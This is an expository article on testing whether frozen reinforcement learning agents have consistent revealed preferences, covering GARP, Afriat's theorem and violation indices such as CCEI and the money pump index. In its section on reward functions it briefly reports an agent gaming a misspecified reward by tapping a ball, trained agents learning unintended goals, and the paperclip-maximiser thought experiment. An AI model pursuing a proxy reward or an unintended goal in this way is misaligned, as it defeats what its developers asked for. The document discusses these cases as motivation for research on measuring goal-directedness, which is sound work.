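# Testing whether trained reinforcement learning agents have consistent revealed preferences

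## What does it mean for a trained agent to have consistent preferences?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts and receives a numerical score, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Revealed preference theory, which comes from economics, is a method for inferring what a chooser prefers from what it picks among the available options. It includes exact tests of whether a single ranking of the options could explain a list of choices (leaving aside the ranking on which everything is equally good). The tests require only the choices and the prices, so the chooser does not have to be a person. Researchers have run them on children, patients with brain damage and worms. Because a trained program also makes choices, the same tests might show how far it acts like something with a goal.

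### The agent

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the field's standard vocabulary at length. An *agent* interacts with an *environment*. At each step, the agent observes all or part of the environment's *state* and takes an *action*, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a number. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities of actions. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. *A review on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Mechanics* (2019) illustrates these terms with a board game, where an episode is one game, the state is the position of all the pieces, and the reward may be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie or an unfinished game.

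Training aims at a policy with a high expected *return*. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This small difference is enough to favour the shorter route.

The policy may be a table, or it may be a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights. When training ends, the developer can freeze them, and the policy becomes a fixed function from observations to actions that rewards no longer affect. This gives anyone testing such an agent an advantage over economists. Critics of revealed preference theory have long objected that people's tastes may change between purchases, so contradictory choices may reflect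 a change in tastes rather than inconsistent preferences. Freezing the weights removes most of this problem, but some policies use recurrent networks, which carry a memory of earlier observations, so an agent's second choice can depend on its first even though its weights have not changed.

### Value-based and policy-gradient agents

Two families of algorithm dominate reinforcement learning, and one of Murphy's toy environments is small enough to illustrate both. It has five cells in a column. The agent can move up or down from each of the three middle cells, and entering the top or bottom cell ends the episode. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and no other move gives a reward.

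A *value-based agent* learns how much future reward each action brings and picks the action with the highest estimate. For every state *s* and action *a* it keeps a number Q(s, a), the return to expect from taking *a* now and acting well afterwards. Q-learning, the best-known method, moves that number a little after every step, towards the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state *s′*:

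$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

η sets how far each update moves the estimate. With γ at 0.9, the estimates for the middle cell settle at 0.9 for "down", since the reward arrives on the second step, and at 0.729 for "up", since the agent then needs four steps to reach it. The agent therefore goes down. With γ at 1, both estimates equal 1, and the agent has no reason to choose one over the other. It will still act, so an action alone doesn't show that the agent prefers it.

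A *policy-gradient agent* directly adjusts its action probabilities to raise expected reward. In the middle cell, it might use a single number θ and go down with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is one half when θ is 0. REINFORCE, the simplest such algorithm, waits until the episode ends, then changes θ by the product of the step size, the return that followed the action, and the slope of the action's log-probability. Suppose θ starts at 0, the step size is 1, and the agent goes straight down. The return is 0.9 and the slope is 0.5, so θ rises to 0.45 and the probability of going down rises to 0.61. If the agent leaves by the top instead, the return is 0 and θ stays the same.

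The value-based agent's stored table of values is weak grounds for saying that it has preferences while the policy-gradient agent has only habits. In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) argue against a similar idea in neuroscience, where some researchers favour policy-gradient models of animals because they seem to do without values. They point out that the 0.9 in the REINFORCE update is a value estimate, which the algorithm uses and then discards. Policy-gradient agents need value to learn, though not to act. A value-based agent stores no policy and works one out from its estimates each time it acts. Both families generally converge on the same optimal policy. Actor-critic methods, which count as policy-gradient methods here, train a policy (the actor) alongside a learned value estimate (the critic), and the actor can run alone after training.

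The difference that remains in a finished agent is partly noise. An agent that draws its actions from probabilities may choose differently when it meets the same choice twice. So may a value-based agent if its designer leaves in the random exploration that helped it learn. Murphy compares two common forms of exploration on a pair of actions. ε-greedy exploration ignores the agent's value estimates a fixed fraction of the time and picks an action at random. Boltzmann exploration gives each action a probability that rises with its estimated value. If the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, the ε-greedy agent takes the better action 95% of the time and the Boltzmann agent 55%. If the estimates are 1 and 9, the ε-greedy agent's rate is still 95%, while the Boltzmann agent almost never errs. The ε-greedy agent therefore makes large mistakes as often as small ones, while the Boltzmann agent is inconsistent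 mainly between options it rates about equally. A test that counted contradictions without weighing them would not detect this difference.

### Preferences from choices

The economist Paul Samuelson founded revealed preference theory with a 1938 article in *Economica*. He objected that economists had given up utility as a measurable psychological quantity but still relied on it. Nobody claimed to know by introspection how utility behaves, and he saw no better reason to trust introspection about the concepts that had replaced it. In lecture notes on consumer theory, the economist Alan Isaac describes the aim as ridding the theory of "any vestigial traces of the utility concept", and adds that by 1947 Samuelson accepted that the two approaches could complement each other.

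*Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states the principle in terms of *bundles*, which are lists of quantities, one for each good. If a consumer chose one bundle when another was available, perhaps one that cost less, the consumer has revealed a preference for the chosen bundle. The principle uses only the consumer's choices, not their statements or thoughts.

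*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with fruit, and this example uses its prices. A shopper has $8. On Monday oranges cost $2 and apples $1, and the shopper buys three oranges and two apples. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two oranges and three apples. Each basket costs $8 on the day it is bought but would have cost only $7 on the other day. So on each day the shopper could have bought the other basket and had $1 left for more fruit. If more fruit is better than less, no fixed ranking of baskets can explain both purchases. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this check to chains of choices of any length.

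*Consistency*, then, means that a single utility function, a rule that gives every bundle a number, could account for all the observed choices, with each chosen bundle having the highest number among those within the chooser's budget. Consistency doesn't settle whether anything in the chooser corresponds to that function, and philosophers of economics disagree about this. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish behaviourism, on which preferences merely redescribe behaviour, from mentalism, on which they are as real as electrons, and they defend mentalism. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, keeps the behavioural reading but concedes to critics that the theorist has to take a view of what the chooser believes in order to say what the options are.

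That concession matters a good deal for artificial agents because an experimenter may think an agent faces two different options when its observations do not distinguish them. In Murphy's example, a picture of a door could come from many places in a maze. The experimenter may also leave out something the agent responds to. An agent that alternates between two foods looks inconsistent unless the experimenter also records what it ate last.

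Samuelson's own motive, that nobody can directly observe a shopper's utility function, applies less neatly to trained agents because a developer can inspect every weight of a network. But the weights are unlabeled, and a policy-gradient agent need not contain any table of values. All these agents make choices, so choices are the natural place to start.

### High reward, consistency, goals and reasoning

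People use "rational" and "goal-directed" loosely to mean four different things: earning a high reward, choosing consistently, pursuing a goal, and reasoning about how to reach it. An agent can do some of these without doing the others.

An agent's reward does not show whether its preferences are consistent. An agent that always picks the worst action in the column of cells leaves by the top every time and earns nothing, yet it is entirely consistent, because a utility function equal to the negative of the reward fits everything it does. An agent can also score close to the maximum while making contradictory choices in states it seldom meets, since those states barely affect its average score.

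Researchers on animal behaviour had earlier run into the same confusion, and the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik separated three senses of rationality that they had been mixing up. Economists call a chooser rational if its choices are consistent, whatever it is choosing. Psychologists mean that the chooser reaches its decisions by sound reasoning. Biologists mean that the behaviour serves inclusive fitness, the success of an animal's genes in its own offspring and those of its relatives. Katzen and colleagues adopt the distinction and insist that none of the three is a prerequisite for any other. They studied a worm with 302 neurons, whose food choices satisfy GARP although nobody thinks it deliberates. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) credits Kacelnik and two co-authors with showing that the economists' axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient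 for adaptive behaviour. For a reinforcement learning agent, reward plays roughly the part that fitness plays for the worm.

Goals do not fit neatly into any of Kacelnik's three senses. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system will do. The paper's example is a mouse that goes to whichever side the cheese is on. The hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese predicts which way it goes, and would still do so if someone moved the cheese.

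Katzen and colleagues hold that a chooser who takes X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X cannot be engaged in goal-directed maximisation in any significant sense. That seems right once the experimenter has described the options correctly, and the alternating eater shows how much depends on that description. The inference from consistency to goals in this sense is much weaker. A one-line program that spends half of every budget on each of two goods is consistent, because it always buys the affordable bundle with the largest product of the two quantities. Few people would say that a large product is the program's goal. Philosophers and AI researchers still dispute how much more than consistency a goal requires.

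### Why not just look at the reward function?

A trained agent's preferences may differ from the goal that its developer specified in the reward function. The "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising the expected sum of a received reward captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. Murphy comments that its truth depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns how to specify a goal and does not guarantee that a particular training run will produce a network with that goal.

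Training can fail to find the policy that maximizes reward. Policy-gradient methods are guaranteed only to reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and Q-learning may not converge when a neural network replaces the table of action values. When rewards are rare, the agent may rarely receive the signal it is meant to learn from.

Even if training went well, a subtler gap would remain, because training shapes behaviour in the situations that occur in training. Suppose an agent's reward function values an orange at exactly two apples, but the agent has only ever found the fruits in equal numbers, side by side. It has never had to act on that exchange rate, so when an experimenter first makes it give up one fruit for the other, its choice will depend on how the network happens to generalise. Some agents have even learned a goal quite different from the intended one.

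The same reward function can also lead to different choices. In the column of cells, the agent has a reason to go down from the middle cell when γ is 0.9 but none when γ is 1. Different reward functions can also lead to the same behaviour. Developers often add bonuses to speed up learning, and Murphy describes a class of bonuses that provably shifts the total reward only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same.

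This differs from the better-known problem of *misspecified* reward. If a developer rewards a football-playing agent for touching the ball, the agent may learn to tap the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win. In that case, the reward function describes the agent's behaviour quite well but fails to describe what the developer wanted.

The gap between reward and preference is one reason people who study risks from AI want an independent measure of an agent's preferences. MacDermott and colleagues call goal-directedness a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI, and note that some prominent researchers would rather build systems that are not agents at all. If a system acts as if it were maximising something, we can expect it to keep pursuing that thing in situations its developers never tried, by whatever means are available. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment,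 a system rewarded for making paper clips, and given no other limits, turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. A system that only repeats trained responses would not fail in this way, though it may fail in many others. Some writers argue that sufficiently capable agents will come to look like maximisers however they are trained, but others reject this argument.

To test whether a trained reinforcement learning agent, value-based or policy-gradient, has consistent preferences, we can freeze its weights and let it choose among bundles of goods under many combinations of prices and budget. We can then calculate whether one utility function could account for all the choices. If none could, we can calculate how far the choices depart from consistency and how likely it is that a chooser with no preferences would have done as well. Argument and experiment are needed to establish whether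 the resulting score also measures *goal-directedness*, the degree to which steering towards some outcome explains what the agent does.

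## How does GARP decide whether choices fit a utility function?

GARP needs only the two price lists and two baskets from the shopper who swapped baskets. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test whether choices fit utility maximisation by comparing costs, without assuming a formula for the shopper's utility.

### Two agents with the same budgets

Suppose two agents each twice choose quantities of two goods, with a budget of 12 each time. The prices are (1, 2) in the first observation, meaning that a unit of the first good costs 1 and a unit of the second costs 2, and (2, 1) in the second observation. One agent chooses (2, 5) and then (5, 2), buying more units of the expensive good each time. The other chooses (8, 2) and then (2, 8), buying more units of the cheaper good.

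| Bundle | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 12, chosen | 9 |
| (5, 2) | 9 | 12, chosen |
| (8, 2) | 12, chosen | 18 |
| (2, 8) | 18 | 12, chosen |

The agent that favours the more expensive good makes inconsistent choices. It bought (2, 5) for 12 when (5, 2) cost 9, then bought (5, 2) for 12 when (2, 5) cost 9. The choices of the agent that favours the cheaper good don't conflict, because each time the other bundle it chose would have cost 18, more than it could afford.

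Neither of the contradictory choices violates GARP on its own. An agent that chooses (2, 5) and then (2, 8) also buys mostly the more expensive good the first time, but it satisfies GARP because a preference for the second good could explain both choices.

### The weak, strong and generalized axioms

Write $x_t$ for the bundle chosen in observation *t*, $p_t$ for the prices, and $p_t \cdot x$ for the cost of a bundle *x* at those prices. Bundle $x_t$ is *directly* revealed preferred to $x_s$ if $x_s$ cost no more when the agent chose $x_t$. It is *strictly* directly revealed preferred if $x_s$ cost less:

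$$x_t \, R^0 \, x_s \ \text{ if } \ p_t\cdot x_t \ge p_t \cdot x_s, \qquad\qquad x_t \, P^0 \, x_s \ \text{ if } \ p_t\cdot x_t > p_t \cdot x_s$$

A strict link means that $x_s$ cost less than $x_t$. The agent could then have had $x_s$ plus a little more of everything, so $x_t$ must be better. If the two bundles cost the same, the agent may have been indifferent between them. The notation $x_t \, R \, x_s$ means that a chain of direct links leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$. Economists call the preference *indirect* when the chain passes through other bundles.

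Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma, in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, set out the three standard axioms in these terms:

- The weak axiom (WARP): if $x_t \, R^0 \, x_s$ and the bundles differ, then not $x_s \, R^0 \, x_t$. Two different bundles never beat each other directly.
- The strong axiom (SARP): if $x_t \, R \, x_s$ and the bundles differ, then not $x_s \, R^0 \, x_t$. The same rule now covers chains.
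- The generalized axiom (GARP): if $x_t \, R \, x_s$, then not $x_s \, P^0 \, x_t$. Chains may close into a loop, but only if no link in the loop is strict.

Samuelson proposed the weak axiom in 1938, and Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong one in 1950. Both assumed that an economist could observe what a consumer would buy at every possible price. Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967 and asked what an economist could establish from a finite list of purchases. Demuynck and Hjertstrand recount that Afriat called his condition "cyclical consistency" and that Varian later renamed it GARP.

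GARP checks chains of choices because an agent's choices can be inconsistent even when no two of them contradict each other. For example, suppose an agent has a budget of 12 to spend on three goods. It buys (3, 0, 3) at prices (1, 2, 3), then (3, 3, 0) at prices (3, 1, 2), and then (0, 3, 3) at prices (2, 3, 1). When it bought the first bundle, it could have bought the second for 9, so its choice reveals that it prefers the first to the second. In the same way, it reveals that it prefers the second to the third and the third to the first. The remaining bundle would have cost 15 each time, which is over budget, so no two bundles are each revealed preferred to the other. WARP therefore holds, but SARP and GARP fail because the three preferences form a cycle.

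With only two goods, checking pairs of choices is enough, provided that the pairwise rule tolerates ties as GARP does. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) cite proofs of this in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. With more goods, longer loops can occur without a pairwise violation, but the test doesn't become stricter overall. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, for a fixed number of observations, almost any set of choices passes once there are enough goods.

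SARP and GARP differ over ties. Suppose an agent faces the prices (1, 2) twice and chooses (8, 2) once and (6, 3) once. Both bundles cost 12. These choices violate SARP because the agent turned down each bundle in favour of the other, but they satisfy GARP because the agent may value the two equally. SARP is the right test for a utility function with exactly one best bundle in every budget. That requirement is too strict for a trained agent, which has to pick a bundle even when its estimates tie.

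### Afriat's theorem

A utility function rationalises a set of choices if, in every observation, no affordable bundle has higher utility than the chosen one. Afriat's theorem concerns any finite list of choices made from ordinary budgets, where each good has a constant positive price. It establishes that the following three statements are either all true or all false:

1. The choices satisfy GARP.
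2. There is a number $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each observation such that, for every pair of observations *s* and *t*,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t\cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

3. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the choices.

The formulas in the second statement are the *Afriat inequalities*. Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret $u_t$ as the utility of the bundle chosen in observation *t* and $\lambda_t$ as the extra utility that one more unit of budget would have brought. Each inequality then sets an upper limit on the utility of another bundle. The limit is $u_t$ plus $\lambda_t$ times the difference in cost, at prices $p_t$, between the other bundle and the chosen one, where $\lambda_t$ converts the difference from money into utility.

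For the agent that chose (2, 5) and (5, 2), each bundle cost 3 less than the other at the other's prices, which gives

$$u_2 \le u_1 - 3\lambda_1, \qquad u_1 \le u_2 - 3\lambda_2$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the utilities and leaves $0 \le -3(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$. This is impossible because both λs are positive, so no increasing utility function fits the choices.

For the agent that chose (8, 2) and (2, 8), each bundle cost 6 more at the other's prices:

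$$u_2 \le u_1 + 6\lambda_1, \qquad u_1 \le u_2 + 6\lambda_2$$

Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 solves these easily. The solution also supplies a utility function. Each observation gives a ceiling on the utility of any bundle (*a*, *b*), and the function takes the lower of the two:

$$U(a,b) = \min\{\,a + 2b - 12,\ \ 2a + b - 12\,\}$$

Both chosen bundles have a utility of 0. Any bundle that costs 12 or less at prices (1, 2) makes the first expression zero or negative, so its utility can't be higher than that of (8, 2). The same reasoning with the second expression shows that no affordable bundle has a higher utility than (2, 8).

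Many utility functions besides this one fit the choices. For example, √*a* + √*b* has its maximum at (8, 2) under the first budget and at (2, 8) under the second. Both of these functions rate the two bundles equally, but setting $u_2$ to 3 instead of 0 also satisfies the inequalities and gives a function that ranks (2, 8) above (8, 2). The agent's choices therefore don't determine which of the two bundles it prefers. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using such theorems to evaluate AI systems and notes that many utility functions may fit one finite set of choices. Passing the test shows that some utility function fits, but not which one, if any, the agent's training produced.

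One utility function can also fit different agents' choices. The function with the two ceilings also fits an agent that ignores prices and takes (4, 4) both times. That bundle costs 12 under either budget and has a utility of 0, like the other agent's choices. A network that always produced the same affordable output would pass GARP.

### Why a pass is enough

The easy half of the theorem is that anything that maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP. Utility can't rise along a chain of revealed preference, and it falls at every strict link, so a loop with a strict link would require the starting bundle to have a lower utility than itself, which is impossible.

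Surprisingly, choices need only satisfy GARP to fit a utility function, so no further test of those choices could rule one out. Dziewulski and colleagues prove this by building the Afriat numbers one layer at a time. They give each bundle at the top of the revealed ranking a utility of 0 and a λ of 1, then move down. Each lower bundle gets a utility low enough to fit under the ceilings set by the bundles above it, then a λ large enough that its own ceiling is above their utilities.

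That last step always works because a lower bundle is never revealed preferred to a higher one. The higher bundle was therefore unaffordable at the lower bundle's prices, so the cost difference is positive and a large enough λ raises the ceiling as far as necessary. GARP is needed within a layer, where it rules out strict links between bundles that share a loop.

The agent that took (2, 5) and then (2, 8) gives the simplest example of the procedure. At prices (2, 1) it chose (2, 8) for 12 when it could have had (2, 5) for 9, so (2, 8) ranks higher and gets a utility of 0. With λ = 1 for this choice, the utility of (2, 5) can be at most 0 − 3, so that bundle gets −3. At prices (1, 2) the agent chose (2, 5), and (2, 8) would have cost 6 more. This choice caps the utility of (2, 8) at −3 + 6λ, which allows the assigned value of 0 if this second λ is at least one half.

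Andrews points out that if a system's choices pass GARP, no other test of those choices can rule out that the system is maximising some utility function. Testing the system further requires new choices or a narrower hypothesis.

Choices cannot test whether a utility function is concave, at least with ordinary budgets. A utility function is concave if its value at a mixture of two bundles is never below the same mixture of their utilities. The function built from the Afriat numbers exists whenever GARP holds, and it is always concave because it is the minimum of several linear functions. Dziewulski and colleagues show that GARP holds whenever the chooser maximises any preference that is *locally non-satiated*, which means that close to every bundle there is a better one. So even if such a chooser has a non-concave utility function, a concave function will fit the choices just as well.

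Suppose an agent's utility is *a*² + *b*², so it dislikes balanced bundles. It buys (12, 0) at prices (1, 2) and (0, 12) at prices (2, 1). An agent with the concave utility *a* + *b* makes the same choices. On a straight budget line, the first agent always chooses an endpoint, so a concave function can explain its choices despite its dislike of balance. Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that continuity and monotonicity are untestable in the same way.

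### Running the test

For *n* observations, the standard procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the cost of every chosen bundle at every observation's prices. Draw an arrow from *t* to *s* whenever $x_t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x_s$, and mark the arrow if the preference is strict.
2. Take the *transitive closure* of this graph: wherever a path of arrows leads from one observation to another, record that the first reaches the second.
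3. Look for a pair in which *t* reaches *s* and a strict arrow leads from *s* back to *t*. The choices violate GARP if and only if such a pair exists.

The graph for the agent that favours the more expensive good has two strict arrows pointing in opposite directions, so the search immediately finds a cycle. There are no arrows between the two observations for the agent that favours the cheaper good.

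Computing the closure is the slow part. Varian used Warshall's algorithm, which R Documentation's *checkGarp* also describes in a current software package. It checks every observation as a possible link between every pair, so the number of steps grows as *n*³. Talla Nobibon and colleagues avoid computing the closure by sorting the observations into groups within which every member can reach every other, which takes on the order of *n*² steps. GARP holds exactly when no strict arrow joins two members of the same group. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least about *n* log *n* steps.

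With a dozen choices per person, the difference in speed doesn't matter. But a simulated agent can easily make 10,000 choices, and then the slower method takes about 10¹² steps and the faster one about 10⁸. Alternatively, a linear programming solver can find numbers that satisfy the Afriat inequalities or show that none exist.

### What the test assumes

The test has to assume that more is better, because otherwise a utility function that gives every bundle the same number would rationalise any set of choices. Local non-satiation is enough for the theorem, though experimenters usually aim for the simpler condition that the agent always values more of each good. The assumption can be false for a trained agent, for example if it can carry only five items and a sixth may be worth nothing to it.

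The agent must also spend its whole budget. Suppose it chooses (2, 2) both times, spending only 6 of its 12 each time. A tester who treats 6 as the budget will find no violation, since the agent chose the same bundle twice. But the agent could have bought (3, 3) for 9, so its choice contradicts the assumption that more is better. To detect this, the tester needs a record of what the agent could have spent.

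For GARP to test consistency, the tester must record the prices correctly and the agent must respond to them. If a tester swapped the price labels on (8, 2) and (2, 8), each bundle would appear to have cost 18 when the other was available for 12, and a consistent agent would fail badly. An agent that can't observe the prices, or misreads them, may produce the same pattern.

All of the choices must come from the same preferences. With a trained agent, the tester can freeze the weights and reset any memory between choices. Experimenters can't do this with people, so Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in *GARP for Kids*, had participants choose from every menu in a packet before learning which choice they would receive. Participants ate nothing between choices, so eating could not change their appetite. This method works only if participants treat each menu as though it were the only one.

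The list of goods also has to include anything that affects the rate at which the chooser will trade one listed good for another. Demuynck and Hjertstrand point out that studies of a few goods rely on this condition, called *weak separability*. The agent that alternates between two foods breaks it unless the tester records its last meal.

### Curved budgets, whole units and short menus

Prices needn't be constant. A tenth unit may cost more than the first, for example if an agent has to travel farther for each one. The tester then replaces $p_t \cdot x$ with a function that gives the cost of the bundle $x$. Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli proved in 2009 that GARP is still necessary and sufficient for an increasing utility function to fit the choices, provided that the cost function is continuous and always rises with quantity. Requiring the utility function to be concave can now rule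 out some choices that satisfy GARP, which it can't do when prices are constant.

Goods sold only in whole units cause more trouble, because an agent can then fail GARP while maximising an increasing utility function. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a chooser who can buy only whole units and has 3 to spend. At prices (3, 2) it buys one unit of the first good, and at (2, 3) one unit of the second. Each time it could have bought the other good for less, so its choices violate GARP. But the chooser may care only about the total number of units, in which case both choices maximise its utility. It could afford only one unit each time, and the 1 it would have saved by buying the cheaper good was not enough for another. The problem disappears if leftover money goes towards something divisible that the agent values, since wasting money then always lowers its utility.

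Many experiments replace budgets with short menus. Harbaugh and colleagues gave children lists of three to seven bundles of crisps and juice. The chosen bundle is revealed preferred to every other bundle on the menu, and to any bundle that a listed one matches or exceeds in every good. The preference is strict if the listed bundle has more of at least one good. In their example, a child picks (3, 2) from a menu that includes (2, 4), then picks (2, 3) from a menu that includes (4, 2). If the child values every extra unit, the choices contradict each other. The first implies that (3, 2) is better than (2, 3), because (2, 4) contains more than (2, 3). The second implies the reverse, because (4, 2) contains more than (3, 2). If the child might be indifferent to an extra unit, all four bundles could be equally good, and there is no contradiction.

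Cosaert and Demuynck (2015) show in *Revealed preference theory for finite choice sets* that, when choices are made from menus, the tester must decide which of these assumptions to make and whether to require concavity as well. Suppose an agent picks (4, 0) over (3, 3), and (0, 4) over (3, 3). These choices fit an increasing utility function such as *a*³ + *b*³, but no increasing concave one. A concave function would give (2, 2), the midpoint of the two chosen bundles, at least the average of their utilities, and therefore at least the utility of (3, 3). An increasing function must give (3, 3) a higher utility than (2, 2) because it has more of both goods.

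The tester can also build in facts about the goods that ordinary GARP leaves out. Suppose the two goods are payments in two equally likely states, and a chooser facing prices (2, 1) buys (1, 0) when (0, 2) costs the same. A single choice from a linear budget cannot violate GARP, but this chooser gave up an even chance of 2 for an even chance of 1. Hiroki Nishimura, Efe Ok and John Quah showed in 2017 how to replace "more of every good" with another ordering, such as "a better gamble", and this choice violates the resulting version of the axiom.

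Agents that sample their actions from a probability distribution need a different extension of GARP. If such an agent spends its whole budget on one bundle and later spends the same budget, at the same prices, on another, GARP treats the two bundles as tied, though either may conflict with choices made at other prices. With enough repetitions, the tester can estimate how often the agent picks each bundle under each budget. In 2018, Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye worked out when such frequencies could come from an agent that draws an increasing utility function at random for each choice and then maximises it.

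## How large is a violation, and how hard was the test to pass?

GARP gives only a pass or a fail. A policy that contradicts itself once in ten thousand choices, in a violation involving a hundredth of its budget, gets the same fail as a policy that acts at random. A pass can also be uninformative, because on some sets of budgets almost any chooser would pass. A tester therefore also needs to measure the size of the violation and the *power* of the test, which is the probability that a chooser without consistent preferences would have failed it.

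### Four ways to measure a violation

With a budget of 12, the agent that favours the more expensive good bought (2, 5) at prices (1, 2) and (5, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each time, the other bundle would have cost 9.

Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) comes from shrinking the budgets until the contradiction disappears. The tester picks a fraction *e* and counts $x_t$ as revealed preferred to $x_s$ only if $x_s$ cost no more than that fraction of what the agent spent:

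$$e \, p_t\cdot x_t \ge p_t\cdot x_s$$

A smaller *e* leaves fewer links between bundles and so fewer loops. The CCEI is the largest *e* at which the choices satisfy GARP, or the limit of such values if there is no largest. For this agent, both links are strict when 12*e* is more than 9, so the CCEI is 0.75. To compute the CCEI for a long list of choices, a program tries a value of *e*, runs the GARP test, and moves up or down by half the remaining interval. Ten rounds give the CCEI to within about 0.001.

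Breaking one link is enough to break a loop, so the CCEI depends on the link in each loop where the agent passed up the smallest saving. Suppose the agent had bought (4.5, 3) instead of (5, 2). It could still have bought (2, 5) for 9 instead of spending 12, a saving of 3. But when it did buy (2, 5) for 12, (4.5, 3) would have cost 10.5, a saving of only 1.5. The CCEI would rise to 10.5/12, or 0.875, and the larger saving would have no effect on it.

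Varian proposed in 1990 giving each budget its own fraction. Cutting one of the agent's two budgets to slightly under 75% breaks the loop, so the other can stay whole. The tester must then combine the fractions into one number, and *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) leaves the formula open. If the tester averages the cuts, this agent scores 12.5%.

The *Houtman-Maks index* is the largest share of the choices that satisfy GARP together, regardless of the money involved. Here it is one of two. Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016), in *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, point out that finding the largest consistent subset is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast on every large data set. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses the index for choosers who have a favourite bundle and dislike going beyond it, because the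 CCEI assumes that more is better and needs a fixed point to shrink budgets towards. The same problem arises with an agent that can carry only five items.

The *money pump index*, which Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced in 2011, measures what a trader could earn from the contradiction. The trader buys each bundle at the prices where it costs 9 and sells it to the agent at the prices where the agent pays 12. The trader spends 18 and receives 24, so the profit is a quarter of what the agent spent. For a loop of *m* choices, with $x_{m+1}$ standing for $x_1$, the index is

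$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\cdot(x_i - x_{i+1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\cdot x_i}$$

Long lists of choices contain many loops, and the usual summary is the mean money pump index over all the loops that violate GARP. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example in which three choices form three such loops, with indices of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.2. With 25 choices, there are about 1.2 trillion possible loops of length ten alone, and computing the exact mean is NP-hard. Kader estimates it by sampling small sets of loops from which all the others can be built. This took seconds for the grocery purchases of 396 households. The largest and smallest money pumps are easy to compute exactly.

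The four indices give different pictures of the same choices:

| Choices | CCEI | Average budget cut (Varian) | Choices kept (Houtman-Maks) | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5), then (5, 2) | 0.75 | 12.5% | 1 of 2 | 0.25 |
| (2, 5), then (4.5, 3) | 0.875 | 6.25% | 1 of 2 | 0.19 |
| The three-good loop (3, 0, 3), (3, 3, 0), (0, 3, 3) | 0.75 | 8.3% | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |
| (2, 5), then (4, 4) | 1 | 0% | 1 of 2 | 0.125 |

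### When the CCEI is 1 but GARP fails

The table's last row correctly pairs a GARP violation with a CCEI of 1. When the agent bought (4, 4) for 12, it could have had (2, 5) for 9, so (4, 4) must be strictly better. But when it bought (2, 5) for 12, (4, 4) also cost 12, so (2, 5) must be at least as good. These conclusions contradict each other, which violates GARP. Any cut to the budgets, however small, makes (4, 4) unaffordable in the second comparison and removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1.

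Chen and colleagues use this pair to show that any index that avoids the problem has another. If the agent's choice moves from (4, 4) to (3.99, 4.02), the cost at prices (2, 1) stays the same. At prices (1, 2) the new bundle costs 12.03, which the agent could not have afforded, so GARP holds. An index that changes smoothly with the choices must therefore give the two cases almost the same score, as the CCEI and Varian's index do. An index that gives a perfect score only when GARP holds must jump between them, as the Houtman-Maks and money pump indices do.

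A tester can avoid the ties instead. Andrews proves that if prices are drawn independently from continuous distributions, then with probability 1 the CCEI equals 1 exactly when GARP holds. For any given bundle, the probability of drawing prices at which it costs exactly the budget is zero. The proof also requires that the agent spend its whole budget and that each choice depend only on the current prices and budget, so it does not cover an agent whose choices depend on earlier rounds. Simulated environments often have whole-number prices and small budgets, which make ties common unless the designer takes care to avoid them.

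### What does a CCEI of 0.75 mean?

Empirical papers often describe a chooser with a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20% of its income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste only makes sense relative to a goal the chooser could have reached more cheaply. That goal can't be utility in the ordinary sense, because no utility function fits choices that violate GARP.

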